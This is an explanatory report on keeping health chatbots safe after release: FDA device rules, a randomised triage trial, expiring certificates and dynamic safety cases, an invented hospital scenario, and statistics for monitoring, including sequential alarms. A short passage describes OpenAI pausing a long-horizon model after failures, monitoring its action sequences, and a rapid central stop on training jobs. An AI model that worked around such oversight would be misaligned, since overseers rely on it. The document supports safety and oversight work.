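# Dynamic safety assurance for AI systems: continuous monitoring and staged certification, tested on health chatbots

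## Why a single approval before release fits health chatbots poorly

Dynamic safety assurance means maintaining, for as long as an AI system is in use, the evidence and argument that it is acceptably safe. Under the older practice, premarket authorisation, a maker gathers evidence before release and a regulator uses it to decide whether the maker may sell the product. Regulators have handled medical devices this way for decades, and most proposals for dynamic assurance would keep this procedure and add to it.

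The older practice of a single approval before release suits health chatbots poorly. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and use them to generate replies. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how well such models advise patients on seeking care, cites a poll by the health research organisation KFF in which 32% of US adults said they had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a clinician.

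### How a medical device gets its authorisation

To decide whether a product is a medical device, the United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) begins with its intended use, the purpose its maker claims for it. Evidence of that purpose includes the maker's statements, the product's design and the way the company distributes it. Software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent disease, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's digital health advisers. Wellness apps unrelated to any disease and software for hospital administration fall outside this definition. For some low-risk products that may meet it, the FDA announces that it does not intend to enforce legal requirements that still apply, a policy called enforcement discretion. One example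 is an app that looks up reported interactions between a herb and a drug.

The FDA then assigns each device to Class I, II or III according to risk, with stricter controls at each step up. Most Class I products need no review before sale. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, the most demanding route. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can usually file a 510(k) notification, arguing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. If no predicate exists, the maker files a De Novo request instead.

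The insulin app UpDoc shows the whole sequence. Its maker claimed a narrow use, which was to give adults with type 2 diabetes instructions about their insulin, on prescription, under a plan set by their own clinician. The FDA put UpDoc in Class II as a drug dose calculator, and its predicate was an older insulin-dosing system, d-Nav. The evidence consisted of usability studies with patients and clinicians, plus software files covering design, testing, risk analysis and cybersecurity. The "Clinical Studies" section of the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* reads "Not applicable". The agency received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app on 23 December.

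Clearance covers the product as the FDA reviewed it. In its letter to UpDoc, the FDA (2025) explained that a maker must file again before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has already agreed to the change under a predetermined change control plan. Makers must also report injuries and malfunctions and keep quality records. Even an ordinary authorisation therefore involves some post-market monitoring, which means collecting evidence about a product after release and acting on that evidence.

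UpDoc is also a borderline case. The company bills it as the first FDA-cleared medical software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Yet in September 2026 a spokesperson for the US health department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative devices. UpDoc's language model only conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm computes the dose from the clinician's plan. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan does not mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This design probably explains the discrepancy, because the FDA reserves the term "GenAI-enabled device" for products in which generative methods are integral to the output or function, and it may not count a chat layer of this kind.

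### What a language model changes

A glucose meter takes one kind of input and returns a number. Testers can run it across the range it will meet in use, and the meter a patient buys next year will behave like the one they tested. With a chatbot that gives its own medical advice, testers can't cover the full range of questions patients will ask, and they can't assume it will behave the same way next year.

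Patients can type anything into a health chatbot, and the FDA called it unreasonable to evaluate every conceivable input to a generative model. Any test therefore covers only a sample, and whoever writes the sample has to guess how frightened or confused people will describe their symptoms. The answers also vary. Many earlier AI devices use a locked model, which always returns the same output for the same input. Developers may design a generative model to vary its replies, and even when they don't, a small change of wording can alter the answer. A correct reply in testing is only one of a range of possible replies, so testers need to sample many to learn how often bad ones occur.

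Intended use also becomes harder to define. Suppose a company rebuilds the herb-and-drug app with a generative model and keeps the same description. A user asks about an interaction, the app reports one, and a few messages later it recommends a different combination. The app is now giving treatment advice, which the FDA regulates, but its maker still describes it as a reference tool. The agency returned to this problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the agency's concern that a conversation may open with general information and become more directive turn by turn. A reviewer who reads each answer in isolation would miss this shift.

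Most companies that sell a health chatbot do not train the underlying model. They license a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that many firms build products on and that its developer may change. The FDA has long held that a device maker who uses off-the-shelf software "generally gives up software life cycle control" but remains responsible for the device. The same division now applies to foundation models, which are far less predictable than an operating system. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's account, reports that the agency expects manufacturers to evaluate the finished device, whatever the foundation model's developer has done, and that it asked how they could detect an update. Manufacturers must file again after a significant change, but they can only do so if they know the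 change has happened.

Performance can also slip without any update, because the users or the setting change. Engineers call all such movement drift.

Published research offers a maker little help here because much of it cannot be tied to a particular version of a model. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (Huo, Boyle and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 137 evaluations of chatbots that give health advice or summarise clinical evidence. Only one fully described the version tested, and 36 described none of the model's characteristics. Its literature search ended in October 2023, so reporting may have improved since.

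### A randomised test with members of the public

An Oxford-led experiment provides direct evidence that a test before release can mislead. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked whether a chatbot helps people triage their own symptoms, which means judging how urgent they are and where to seek care. The study circulated as a preprint in 2025 and appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

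Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five courses of action was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that each scenario should bring to mind, and their combined lists became the answer key.

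Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four arms. Participants in three arms consulted a language model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searches the internet before replying). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. For each of up to two scenarios, participants chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Each arm supplied 600 responses.

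The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios directly, 60 times per scenario. The table compares those results with what the same models mentioned when participants questioned them.

| Model | Alone: named a relevant condition | Alone: chose the right course of action | With participants: mentioned a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
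| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

The participants' final answers were worse still. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did not differ measurably in choosing a course of action. Across the study, participants chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

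On average, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own but only about 69% of the time in conversation, largely because people left things out. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Participants then named a relevant condition in their own answers only half as often as the models had in conversation. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. The models also made errors. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

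For a regulator, the more troubling result is that a company could have run the usual substitutes for human testing in good faith and learned almost nothing about how poorly people would do with its model. The researchers scored the models on 236 licensing-exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the humans did, and their scores on each scenario were unrelated to how well real people did on it.

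The study is limited because nobody in it was ill, most of the conditions were common, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. The three tested models chose the wrong course of action more than 40% of the time, even when given the full scenario.

How much a language model helps seems to depend heavily on who is talking to it. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model picked the correct top diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students know which details to report and can judge a list of possible diagnoses. Doctors ordinarily do that work for their patients when they take a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation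 Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests begin after somebody has put the patient's problem into words. It cites a classic outpatient study in which doctors reached the diagnosis they finally accepted from the referral letter and the history alone in 66 of 80 new patients.

The Oxford result supports better testing before release, and Bean and colleagues want developers and regulators to try these systems on real users first. It does not show that approval is futile. But trials with human users are slow. In the Oxford study, sixteen months passed between the last response and journal publication, and a developer can replace a foundation model many times in that period.

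### What approval still does, and three ways to extend it

Approval before release has two advantages over later checks. It can stop a dangerous product before anyone is exposed to it, whereas monitoring relies on data from patients who are already using the product. It also puts the burden of proof on the maker, who can't sell the product until the evidence satisfies the regulator. Once a product is on sale, that burden tends to shift to whoever suspects harm. Clinicians are aware of this. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 provider groups were pressing the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

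UpDoc's case suggests another benefit, which is that a company required to state and defend an intended use has a reason to build a product that stays within it. But the same requirement can also deter companies from pursuing regulated uses. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", with developers keeping to administrative uses until the agency clarifies its requirements.

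Three remedies recur in the proposals and cases that follow. The first is continuous monitoring, which is uninterrupted post-market monitoring: a company or hospital repeats benchmark tests, has clinicians read samples of conversations and watches for drift. It supplements approval. Monitoring produces information but does not by itself change whether the product may be sold, so it protects patients only if somebody has the duty and the power to act on a bad result.

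Staged certification splits one approval into several, with each expansion depending on the chatbot's record at the previous stage. A regulator might first let the chatbot draft replies for a clinician to check, then let it answer routine questions alone, then let it serve a wider range of patients. The maker still has to make its case before each wider release.

Conditional authorisation departs further from a single approval before release. The regulator grants permission on incomplete evidence, the holder undertakes to supply the rest, and the regulator may withdraw permission if that evidence is unfavourable or never arrives. Patients therefore use the product while its maker is still gathering some of the evidence that used to be required before release. If the regulator never withdraws permission, it has in effect just lowered its standard.

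None of the three has to replace approval. Where approval is replaced outright, it is because the authorities have waived it. In a regulatory sandbox, they set some rules aside so that a company can try its product in real use, under supervision and for a limited time. Enforcement discretion can have the same effect, and the FDA's TEMPO pilot already lets selected companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation. Under such arrangements, monitoring has to provide much of the safety assurance that approval would have provided. Some proposals would also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

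In its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty at the time of authorisation in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. The paper does not change policy, according to the agency's web page for it. Accepting more uncertainty is safe only if monitoring can detect a harmful fault before many patients encounter it.

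## Proposals for certificates that expire and safety cases that are kept up to date

Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on it, so several researchers have tried to decide in advance who should act and on what grounds. Their proposals specify what a permission covers, how long it lasts, which findings require it to be reconsidered, and what happens next. Parts of this work go back a decade, but the most detailed designs date from 2026, and hardly anyone has tried them on a working system.

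### Permission for one use in one setting

Dynamic certification, a form of staged certification, began with robots. A delivery drone will meet conditions that its designers cannot list in advance, so a single certification decision is likely to be too lenient in some places and too strict in others. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposed that regulators instead approve specific uses in specific contexts, and revise those approvals as evidence arrives. A drone might then be allowed to carry parcels across a suburb but not a city centre.

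In their example, the drone may fly only while it has a wireless connection. If it loses the connection, it must land where it is and could hit a delivery robot working below. Forced landings are rare in a suburb, where the signal is strong. Concrete buildings weaken the signal in a city, so the same drone running the same software is more dangerous there. Engineers can work out the risk before they build anything, using a Markov decision process, a model that lists the situations the drone can be in and the probability of moving from one to another. They treat the chance of losing the connection as a variable, give it a value for each setting and calculate how likely a collision is. If the figure for the city is too high, they can change the design, for instance by having the drone land only on rooftops.

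Evidence for each pair comes from three kinds of testing. Early-phase testing happens in the laboratory, where engineers check the parts and build the model. In transitional testing, they take the system into the real world under tight control and deliberately put it in hard situations to find where it fails. Confirmatory testing is supervised use within the approved pairs. It should show how reliable the system is and whether its definition of success matches its users'. Supervision can loosen as the record grows, and the system can be returned to an earlier kind of testing after a bad result. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this sort of certification as a process that "terminates yet starts again".

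Bakirtzis and colleagues took the idea from drug regulation, where a new medicine is first given to a few closely monitored patients before it is used more widely. They call this an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work. The comparison fits chatbots less well because a language model may change from one trial to the next, while a drug's composition stays the same.

In a later chapter in *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth*, Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2024) add that overseers should be able to restrict or revoke a permission if performance declines or a new risk appears. They acknowledge that somebody still has to choose the measures and set the thresholds for widening or narrowing a permission, and that the scheme assumes a regulator or independent expert who can recognise and enforce good behaviour. They warn that without better methods of prediction and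 testing, dynamic certification could become a checklist for the "deploy and monitor" regulation it was supposed to improve on.

For a health chatbot, one pair might be explaining wound care to English-speaking adults recovering from hip surgery. Granting permission separately for each pair suits chatbots well, because good results in one language or patient group are little evidence of good results in another. The modelling is harder to apply to chatbots. A drone's position fits on a grid, but nobody has an equally reliable model of what a frightened patient will type, and in the Oxford trial simulated patients poorly predicted how real people fared. Chatbot makers would therefore have to rely more on controlled tests with real users.

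### Safety arguments that can go out of date

A safety case sets out the reasons for the decision that a certificate records. Its writer breaks a broad claim, such as "this chatbot is safe enough for patients at home", into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and argue that developers of the most capable AI models should write them too.

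The evidence in a safety case can go out of date. Suppose tests of a chatbot running one version of a language model support the claim that it always refers patients with urgent symptoms. When the developer installs the next version, those tests no longer support the claim, even if no patient has yet received a bad answer. In 2015 the safety engineers Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers link the safety argument to data from the system in operation and revise it as the data come in. The remaining step was to make the system's permission to operate depend on that argument, so that somebody has to act when a claim fails.

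### Three designs from 2026

The strictest connection comes from Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, who wants a licence for each deployment of an AI system and not for the model behind it. The applicant describes the model, its data, the actions it can take, the human oversight, the shutdown controls and the intended use. Assessors then score the deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment (how well it follows human goals and professional norms), effects on third parties, control and auditability. Each jurisdiction sets thresholds for each field of use, and every score has to reach its threshold, so a chatbot with excellent records could not make up for weak shutdown controls. In safety-critical fields, the lower end of each score's confidence interval has to clear the bar as well. (Saparning defines the risk score as the probability and severity of harm, yet a deployment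 needs a high score to pass, so the scale presumably runs in reverse.)

An approved operator receives a signed digital certificate with a scope, any conditions and an expiry date. It also contains a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint of the evidence file that would reveal later tampering but not whether the tests in the file were any good. Hospitals and insurers could check the certificate automatically. A serious incident, inaccurate evidence, a change beyond the approved scope or tighter thresholds could each lead to suspension or revocation. Saparning would let regulators, insurers and infrastructure operators all end an authorisation, and expects insurers to do most of the enforcing by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

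*Operational AI Deployment Assurance* (Alsayed, 2026) puts more steps between running and stopping. A system is always in one of five states: Deployable, Restricted, Reassessment Required, Escalated Governance or Blocked. It moves down when the warning signs worsen and can move back up after a successful repair and a fresh assessment. The warning signs are gaps in error rates between demographic groups, conflicts between different measures of fairness, and large swings in the results after small changes in settings. A formula combines them into one score, which Alsayed intends to help people make decisions, not to trigger them automatically. The states have no fixed term, so reassessment depends on events.

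Alsayed tested the scheme offline on facial recognition results. The original system scored 0.48, which put it in Escalated Governance. After a repair that balanced the batches of training data, it scored 0.71 and moved to Restricted. A different repair raised the score only to 0.52, or Reassessment Required. These figures are hard to rely on, because Alsayed chose the formula's weights by judgement and no single set of positive weights produces both 0.48 and 0.71 from the published inputs. The state also depended heavily on the system's decision threshold. It was Blocked at 0.3 and Deployable at 0.8. The ladder of states would still be useful for a chatbot, but the operator would need other signals, such as missed emergencies or complaints, because a chatbot has no equivalent threshold.

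*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework published by an independent researcher in November, gives the fullest account of how evidence relates to permission to deploy. It amounts to a dynamic safety case with rules for what happens when the case weakens. Permission covers a "configured system", meaning the model together with its prompts, tools, data sources, safeguards and setting, so a new prompt can matter as much as a new model. Before running a test, evaluators must set the highest failure rate they will tolerate. They mark each claim about the system as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. If a claim about serious harm is unresolved, nobody may approve full deployment.

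Every authorisation record states who gave the authorisation and when it ends. Srivastava writes that an expired authorisation "is no authorization." The record also lists the conditions that would invalidate the authorisation and the monitoring that would detect them. Where serious harm is possible, the person giving the authorisation can be neither the evaluator nor the owner of the business. The five possible decisions are to deploy, restrict, escalate to a higher authority, remediate or stop.

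Full retesting after every small change would be expensive, and Srivastava's answer is a register of evidence. Each entry lists the components that a piece of evidence depends on and how strongly. When a component changes, the operator looks up the consequence:

| Evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
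| To a relevant degree | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripherally | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing permission until a stated deadline, but it cannot justify expanding the system's authority. If evidence becomes invalid, the claim it supported becomes unresolved again, and the authoriser must reconsider any permission that relied on it.

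The table works only if the operator knows what changed and by how much, and operators often don't know this when another company runs the foundation model. It also doesn't cover a long series of patches that together amount to a major change. Srivastava acknowledges this and tells organisations to set their own limit.

Authorisations for the most worrying risks would last at most 90 days, with daily checks of the warning signals, weekly human reviews and monthly tests of the safeguards. Lower-priority systems could run for up to a year. Srivastava offers these intervals as illustrations and did not derive them from data.

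### An invented chatbot, from release to re-approval

Suppose a hospital group builds a chatbot for people recovering at home from hip replacements. It answers questions about wound care, exercises and appointments. The group's safety officer, who has no part in the project, authorises it for 200 English-speaking adults at one hospital for 90 days.

The most important claim in the safety case is that any message suggesting a blood clot or an infection leads to an urgent referral. Former patients tested this before release by describing such symptoms in their own words. The authorisation record lists three events that would invalidate the authorisation: a missed warning sign, a change of model version, and a backlog of more than two days in the nurses' review of conversations.

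On day 41 a nurse reads an exchange in which a patient described a swollen, painful calf and the chatbot suggested rest. She phones the patient, who has a clot and gets treatment in time. This refutes the claim, so the officer cannot leave the full authorisation in place.

Srivastava's rules don't allow her to cut the service to 50 patients and carry on, because each of the 50 would face the same danger. She may keep part of the service running only if a safeguard outside the model, already shown to work, prevents the failure from reaching anyone. Before release, the hospital built and tested a switch that sends every typed message to the nurses and leaves patients with a menu of answers written by clinicians. She uses it that afternoon. If nobody had tested the switch, she would have had to stop the service altogether.

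The project team finds that the model's developer replaced the version on day 38 without telling the hospital. The team moves to a version that does not change and rewrites the chatbot's instructions. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence, so a group outside the project tests the revised chatbot with new questions and new volunteers. On day 75 the officer signs a new authorisation for 50 patients and 30 days. After a month without problems she restores the original limit of 200 patients, and a month later she adds a second hospital. A Spanish version would have to go through the whole process from the start.

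The alarm came quickly here because nurses read every conversation and the fault was obvious. If the fault were rarer, or the review covered only a sample of conversations, many more patients might get bad advice before the alarm was raised.

### What people have tried so far

Saparning's certificate has not been put into practice. Srivastava has applied R-BED to an invented customer-service agent that issues refunds and has written software that checks some of the rules. No organisation has tested whether the framework prevents harm, and Srivastava concedes that a record can satisfy every rule and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor. Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrated dynamic certification with the simplified drone scenario.

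The same is true of AI systems more generally. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of practical mechanisms for governing machine learning in use. More of the studies proposed an architecture or a prototype than tested one in realistic conditions or over a long period. The mechanisms rarely joined monitoring, record-keeping and human accountability into a working loop.

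One of the more concrete trials in health care concerns the decision to release a chatbot. A University of Utah team built a text-messaging service, in English and Spanish, to connect tobacco users at community health centres with the state's quitline. The team then added a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which drew on documents chosen by experts. The chatbot did well in early testing, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad answers, and the team planned to review its conversations every week. The project's leaders still hesitated to release it because they had no concrete benchmark for when it was ready. *An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit* (King, Banks and colleagues, 2026) describes the test the team devised in response.

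Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from a different company, wrote 100 questions on 25 relevant topics and 50 questions unrelated to tobacco. Three experts separately judged each of the chatbot's answers. An answer was problematic if it gave specific medical advice, recommended a medicine by name, offered help with quitting without a referral to the quit services, used biased language or included made-up information.

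To pass, the chatbot could have no more than 5% of its answers flagged by two or more experts. Agreement among the experts also had to reach at least 0.80 on AC1, a coefficient that adjusts for agreement by chance. Any expert who saw a serious danger could force a wider review, regardless of how many answers were flagged.

The English chatbot passed. Two or more experts flagged 3 of the 100 relevant answers and 2 of the 50 off-topic ones, with agreement of 0.85 and 0.96. When they reviewed the flagged answers again, they found none unsafe. In Spanish, only 68 of the 100 relevant answers were acceptable, and nearly all the answers about medication options were problematic. Agreement was just 0.45, so the experts had no shared standard in Spanish and the count of 68 is rough. The team attributed much of the failure to its own preparation, because the questions were machine translations and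 only some of the reference documents were fully in Spanish. It sent the Spanish version back for revision. In Bakirtzis and colleagues' terms, the chatbot had earned approval only in the English context.

No tobacco users took part in the test, and 100 questions can easily miss a rare fault. King and colleagues present the framework as a check before first release. If the chatbot fails, the team revises it and repeats the test with new questions. They do not propose the framework for managing the chatbot after release, and they warn that it may be too weak on its own for clinical settings. Utah's phased pilot of AI prescription renewals goes further, because a public authority widens or withholds permission while patients use the system.

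*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the US health-policy think tank Paragon Health Institute, calls for manufacturers and hospitals to monitor devices voluntarily after release, because the FDA is short of staff and has limited power to order monitoring. If a device keeps learning from new data, they would rerun the tests from its original FDA submission at one, three, six and twelve months after release, and then every year.

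Paragon prefers continuous monitoring of real outputs for language models, whose answers vary. Hospitals would count errors such as false statements and citations of nonexistent sources, then pool the anonymised totals in a shared registry. Data from twenty hospitals might reveal a fault too rare for one to notice. The manufacturer and the hospitals would examine a bad trend first and report it to the FDA if the device itself seemed to be the cause.

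Repeating the old tests takes little effort, but King and colleagues recommend new questions after each revision because a model can do well on a familiar set and badly elsewhere. Under Paragon's scheme, the company with the most to lose from a bad trend would also be the first to see it. The scheme relies on hospitals to record errors, so it would miss chatbots that people use at home without any hospital's involvement. A failed test would not end anyone's permission. The institute still lists pilots as a next step.

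OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real case outside health care that is much like the invented hospital's. When OpenAI staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and the company paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before it restored limited access.

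OpenAI has since made the process more formal. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour they want. The company called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

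OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with a review before each move to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. When staff start using a model, it undergoes alignment tests and close monitoring. Public release adds protection against misuse.

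OpenAI builds the models, gathers the evidence and makes the decisions. Srivastava would rate evidence from the team that built the system lowest for independence, and evidence from an outside party with no commercial interest in the outcome highest. OpenAI has begun to give outside evaluators access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

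### When a certificate lapses and people still need the service

The main objection to expiring certificates is that they could cut people off from a system they rely on. For example, 20,000 people might be using a chatbot to help them manage a chronic illness when its certificate expires because the assessor is behind with the paperwork. Under Saparning's scheme, the chatbot would lose its legal permission to operate, and probably its insurance, even though nothing is wrong with it. An insurer could cause the same result by revoking the authorisation, perhaps to limit its own costs.

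How much users would lose if a chatbot were shut down depends on what they use it for. The loss may be small for one-off questions about symptoms, since participants in the Oxford trial who relied on their usual sources did at least as well as those who consulted a chatbot. Someone who is halfway through a course of therapy or depends on daily help with medication could lose more. The 2026 proposals contain no data on what happens to such people after a shutdown, because no real service has yet been shut down under these proposals.

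R-BED is less strict than Saparning's scheme before an authorisation expires. Many changes require only a retest, and the existing authorisation can remain in force until the retest is due. If evidence becomes invalid, a person reviews the authorisation rather than it ending automatically. Once the authorisation expires, however, the operator needs a new one to continue. An authorisation also cannot outlast any evidence it depends on that has a fixed expiry date, so one overdue test could close the service.

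Restricting a service is better for users than closing it only if there is a fallback. The hypothetical hospital could pass messages to its nurses, but a company with 20,000 users and no clinical staff has nobody to take over, and the day its certificate lapses is too late to find them. Regulators could require a tested fallback before they grant permission.

Abolishing expiry dates would cause a different problem, because permission would continue by default. Routine extensions have much the same effect. The pressure to extend a certificate also grows with the number of users, so a company could make its certificate very hard to withdraw by enrolling people quickly. This is a good reason to cap enrolment until the evidence has been collected.

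The objection is therefore strong against automatic shutdown over late paperwork, but much weaker against expiry itself. Evidence of serious harm should stop the affected function at once. If renewal is late, the service could close to new users while existing users keep a restricted version for a fixed period. That period would have to be final, and long enough to finish the tests or move those users to other care. R-BED could accommodate this rule because a decision to restrict already specifies whom it covers and for how long.

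## How much monitoring can show, and how fast

Srivastava sets a 90-day limit on the riskiest authorisations. How much monitoring can show in that time depends on how many conversations the chatbot has, how many of them someone checks, and how rare the failure is. Common faults show up within weeks, but rare ones can take years to detect.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a chatbot fails dangerously in a proportion p of its conversations, and that the conversations are independent, so one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. Each conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and n in a row go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run doesn't show that p is zero, because a chatbot with a small p will often get through n conversations without a failure. Statisticians therefore ask how large p could be before a run this clean became a 1-in-20 fluke. They set

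(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and take natural logarithms of both sides. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore roughly 3/n. This is the rule of three.

A short trial with no incidents can establish little about a chatbot's safety. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to Google's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every chat live, with instructions to stop it for reasons such as possible clinical harm, and none had to be stopped. By the rule of three, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be as high as 3%, or 300 a day in a service with 10,000 daily conversations. This bound applies only to patients like those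 in the study. Clinic staff had already judged that they did not need emergency care, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies.

Bounding the failure rate at 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 conversations without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure. The 250-case threshold in Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals could support a bound of 1.2% at best. If the invented hospital's 200 patients each had one conversation a day for 90 days, the resulting 18,000 conversations could support a bound of 1 in 6,000, provided nurses read them all and recognised every failure.

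*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set a maximum failure rate for an AI system and that developers show by sampling that the system meets it. For a car's emergency braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours and ask for 99% confidence. They propose calculating the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. If the sample contains no failures, this method requires n = ln(1/α) / 2δ², where δ is the failure rate to be ruled out and α is the accepted chance of error (0.01 for 99% confidence). The reasoning behind the rule of three requires only ln(1/α) / δ.

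| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases, 95% confidence | Clean cases, 99% confidence | Hoeffding, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any numbers between 0 and 1, so its bounds are no tighter when failures are rare. Levy and Perl call them "notoriously conservative". But even the smaller figure, 4.6 billion conversations, would take a chatbot maker more than 1,200 years to collect at 10,000 a day.

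### Testing as the data arrive

The rule of three assumes a single check of the data, at the end. A monitoring team checks every day, and each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, recount how McPherson, a British statistician, explained this to doctors. A researcher who checks accumulating data ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check, will raise a false alarm nearly 20% of the time. Lowering the chance at each check to 1.07% brings the total back to 5%, but the researcher has to fix the number of checks in advance, and daily monitoring of a chatbot has no set end.

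Sequential tests avoid this problem. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as a betting game. A sceptic starts with £1 and bets every day that the failure rate has risen, reinvesting whatever she has. If the rate is normal, the odds are fair, so she can't expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, her chance of ever reaching £1,000 is then at most 1 in 1,000, however long she plays and however often anyone checks her winnings. If she does reach £1,000, either something very unlikely has happened or the rate is no longer normal.

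Her best bet is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the day's count if the rate has risen divided by its probability if the rate is normal. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of a decade of statistical reform, calls this family of methods the period's most technically novel development. Companies already use these methods in online experiments.

### An alarm for 10,000 conversations a day

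Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and averages one serious failure a day, until an update doubles that average to two. If failures are independent, the number per day follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The likelihood ratio for a day with x failures is then 2ˣ/e. A day with no failures multiplies the sceptic's money by 0.37, a day with one by 0.74, two by 1.47 and three by 2.94.

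Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so each day adds x ln 2 − 1 to the logarithm of her money. At an average of two failures a day, the daily gain is 2 × 0.693 − 1, or about 0.39. The alarm sounds at £1,000, and ln 1,000 is about 6.9, so she needs roughly 18 days on average, though luck could easily shift that by more than a week. By then the chatbot has had about 36 serious failures, half of which would have happened without the update.

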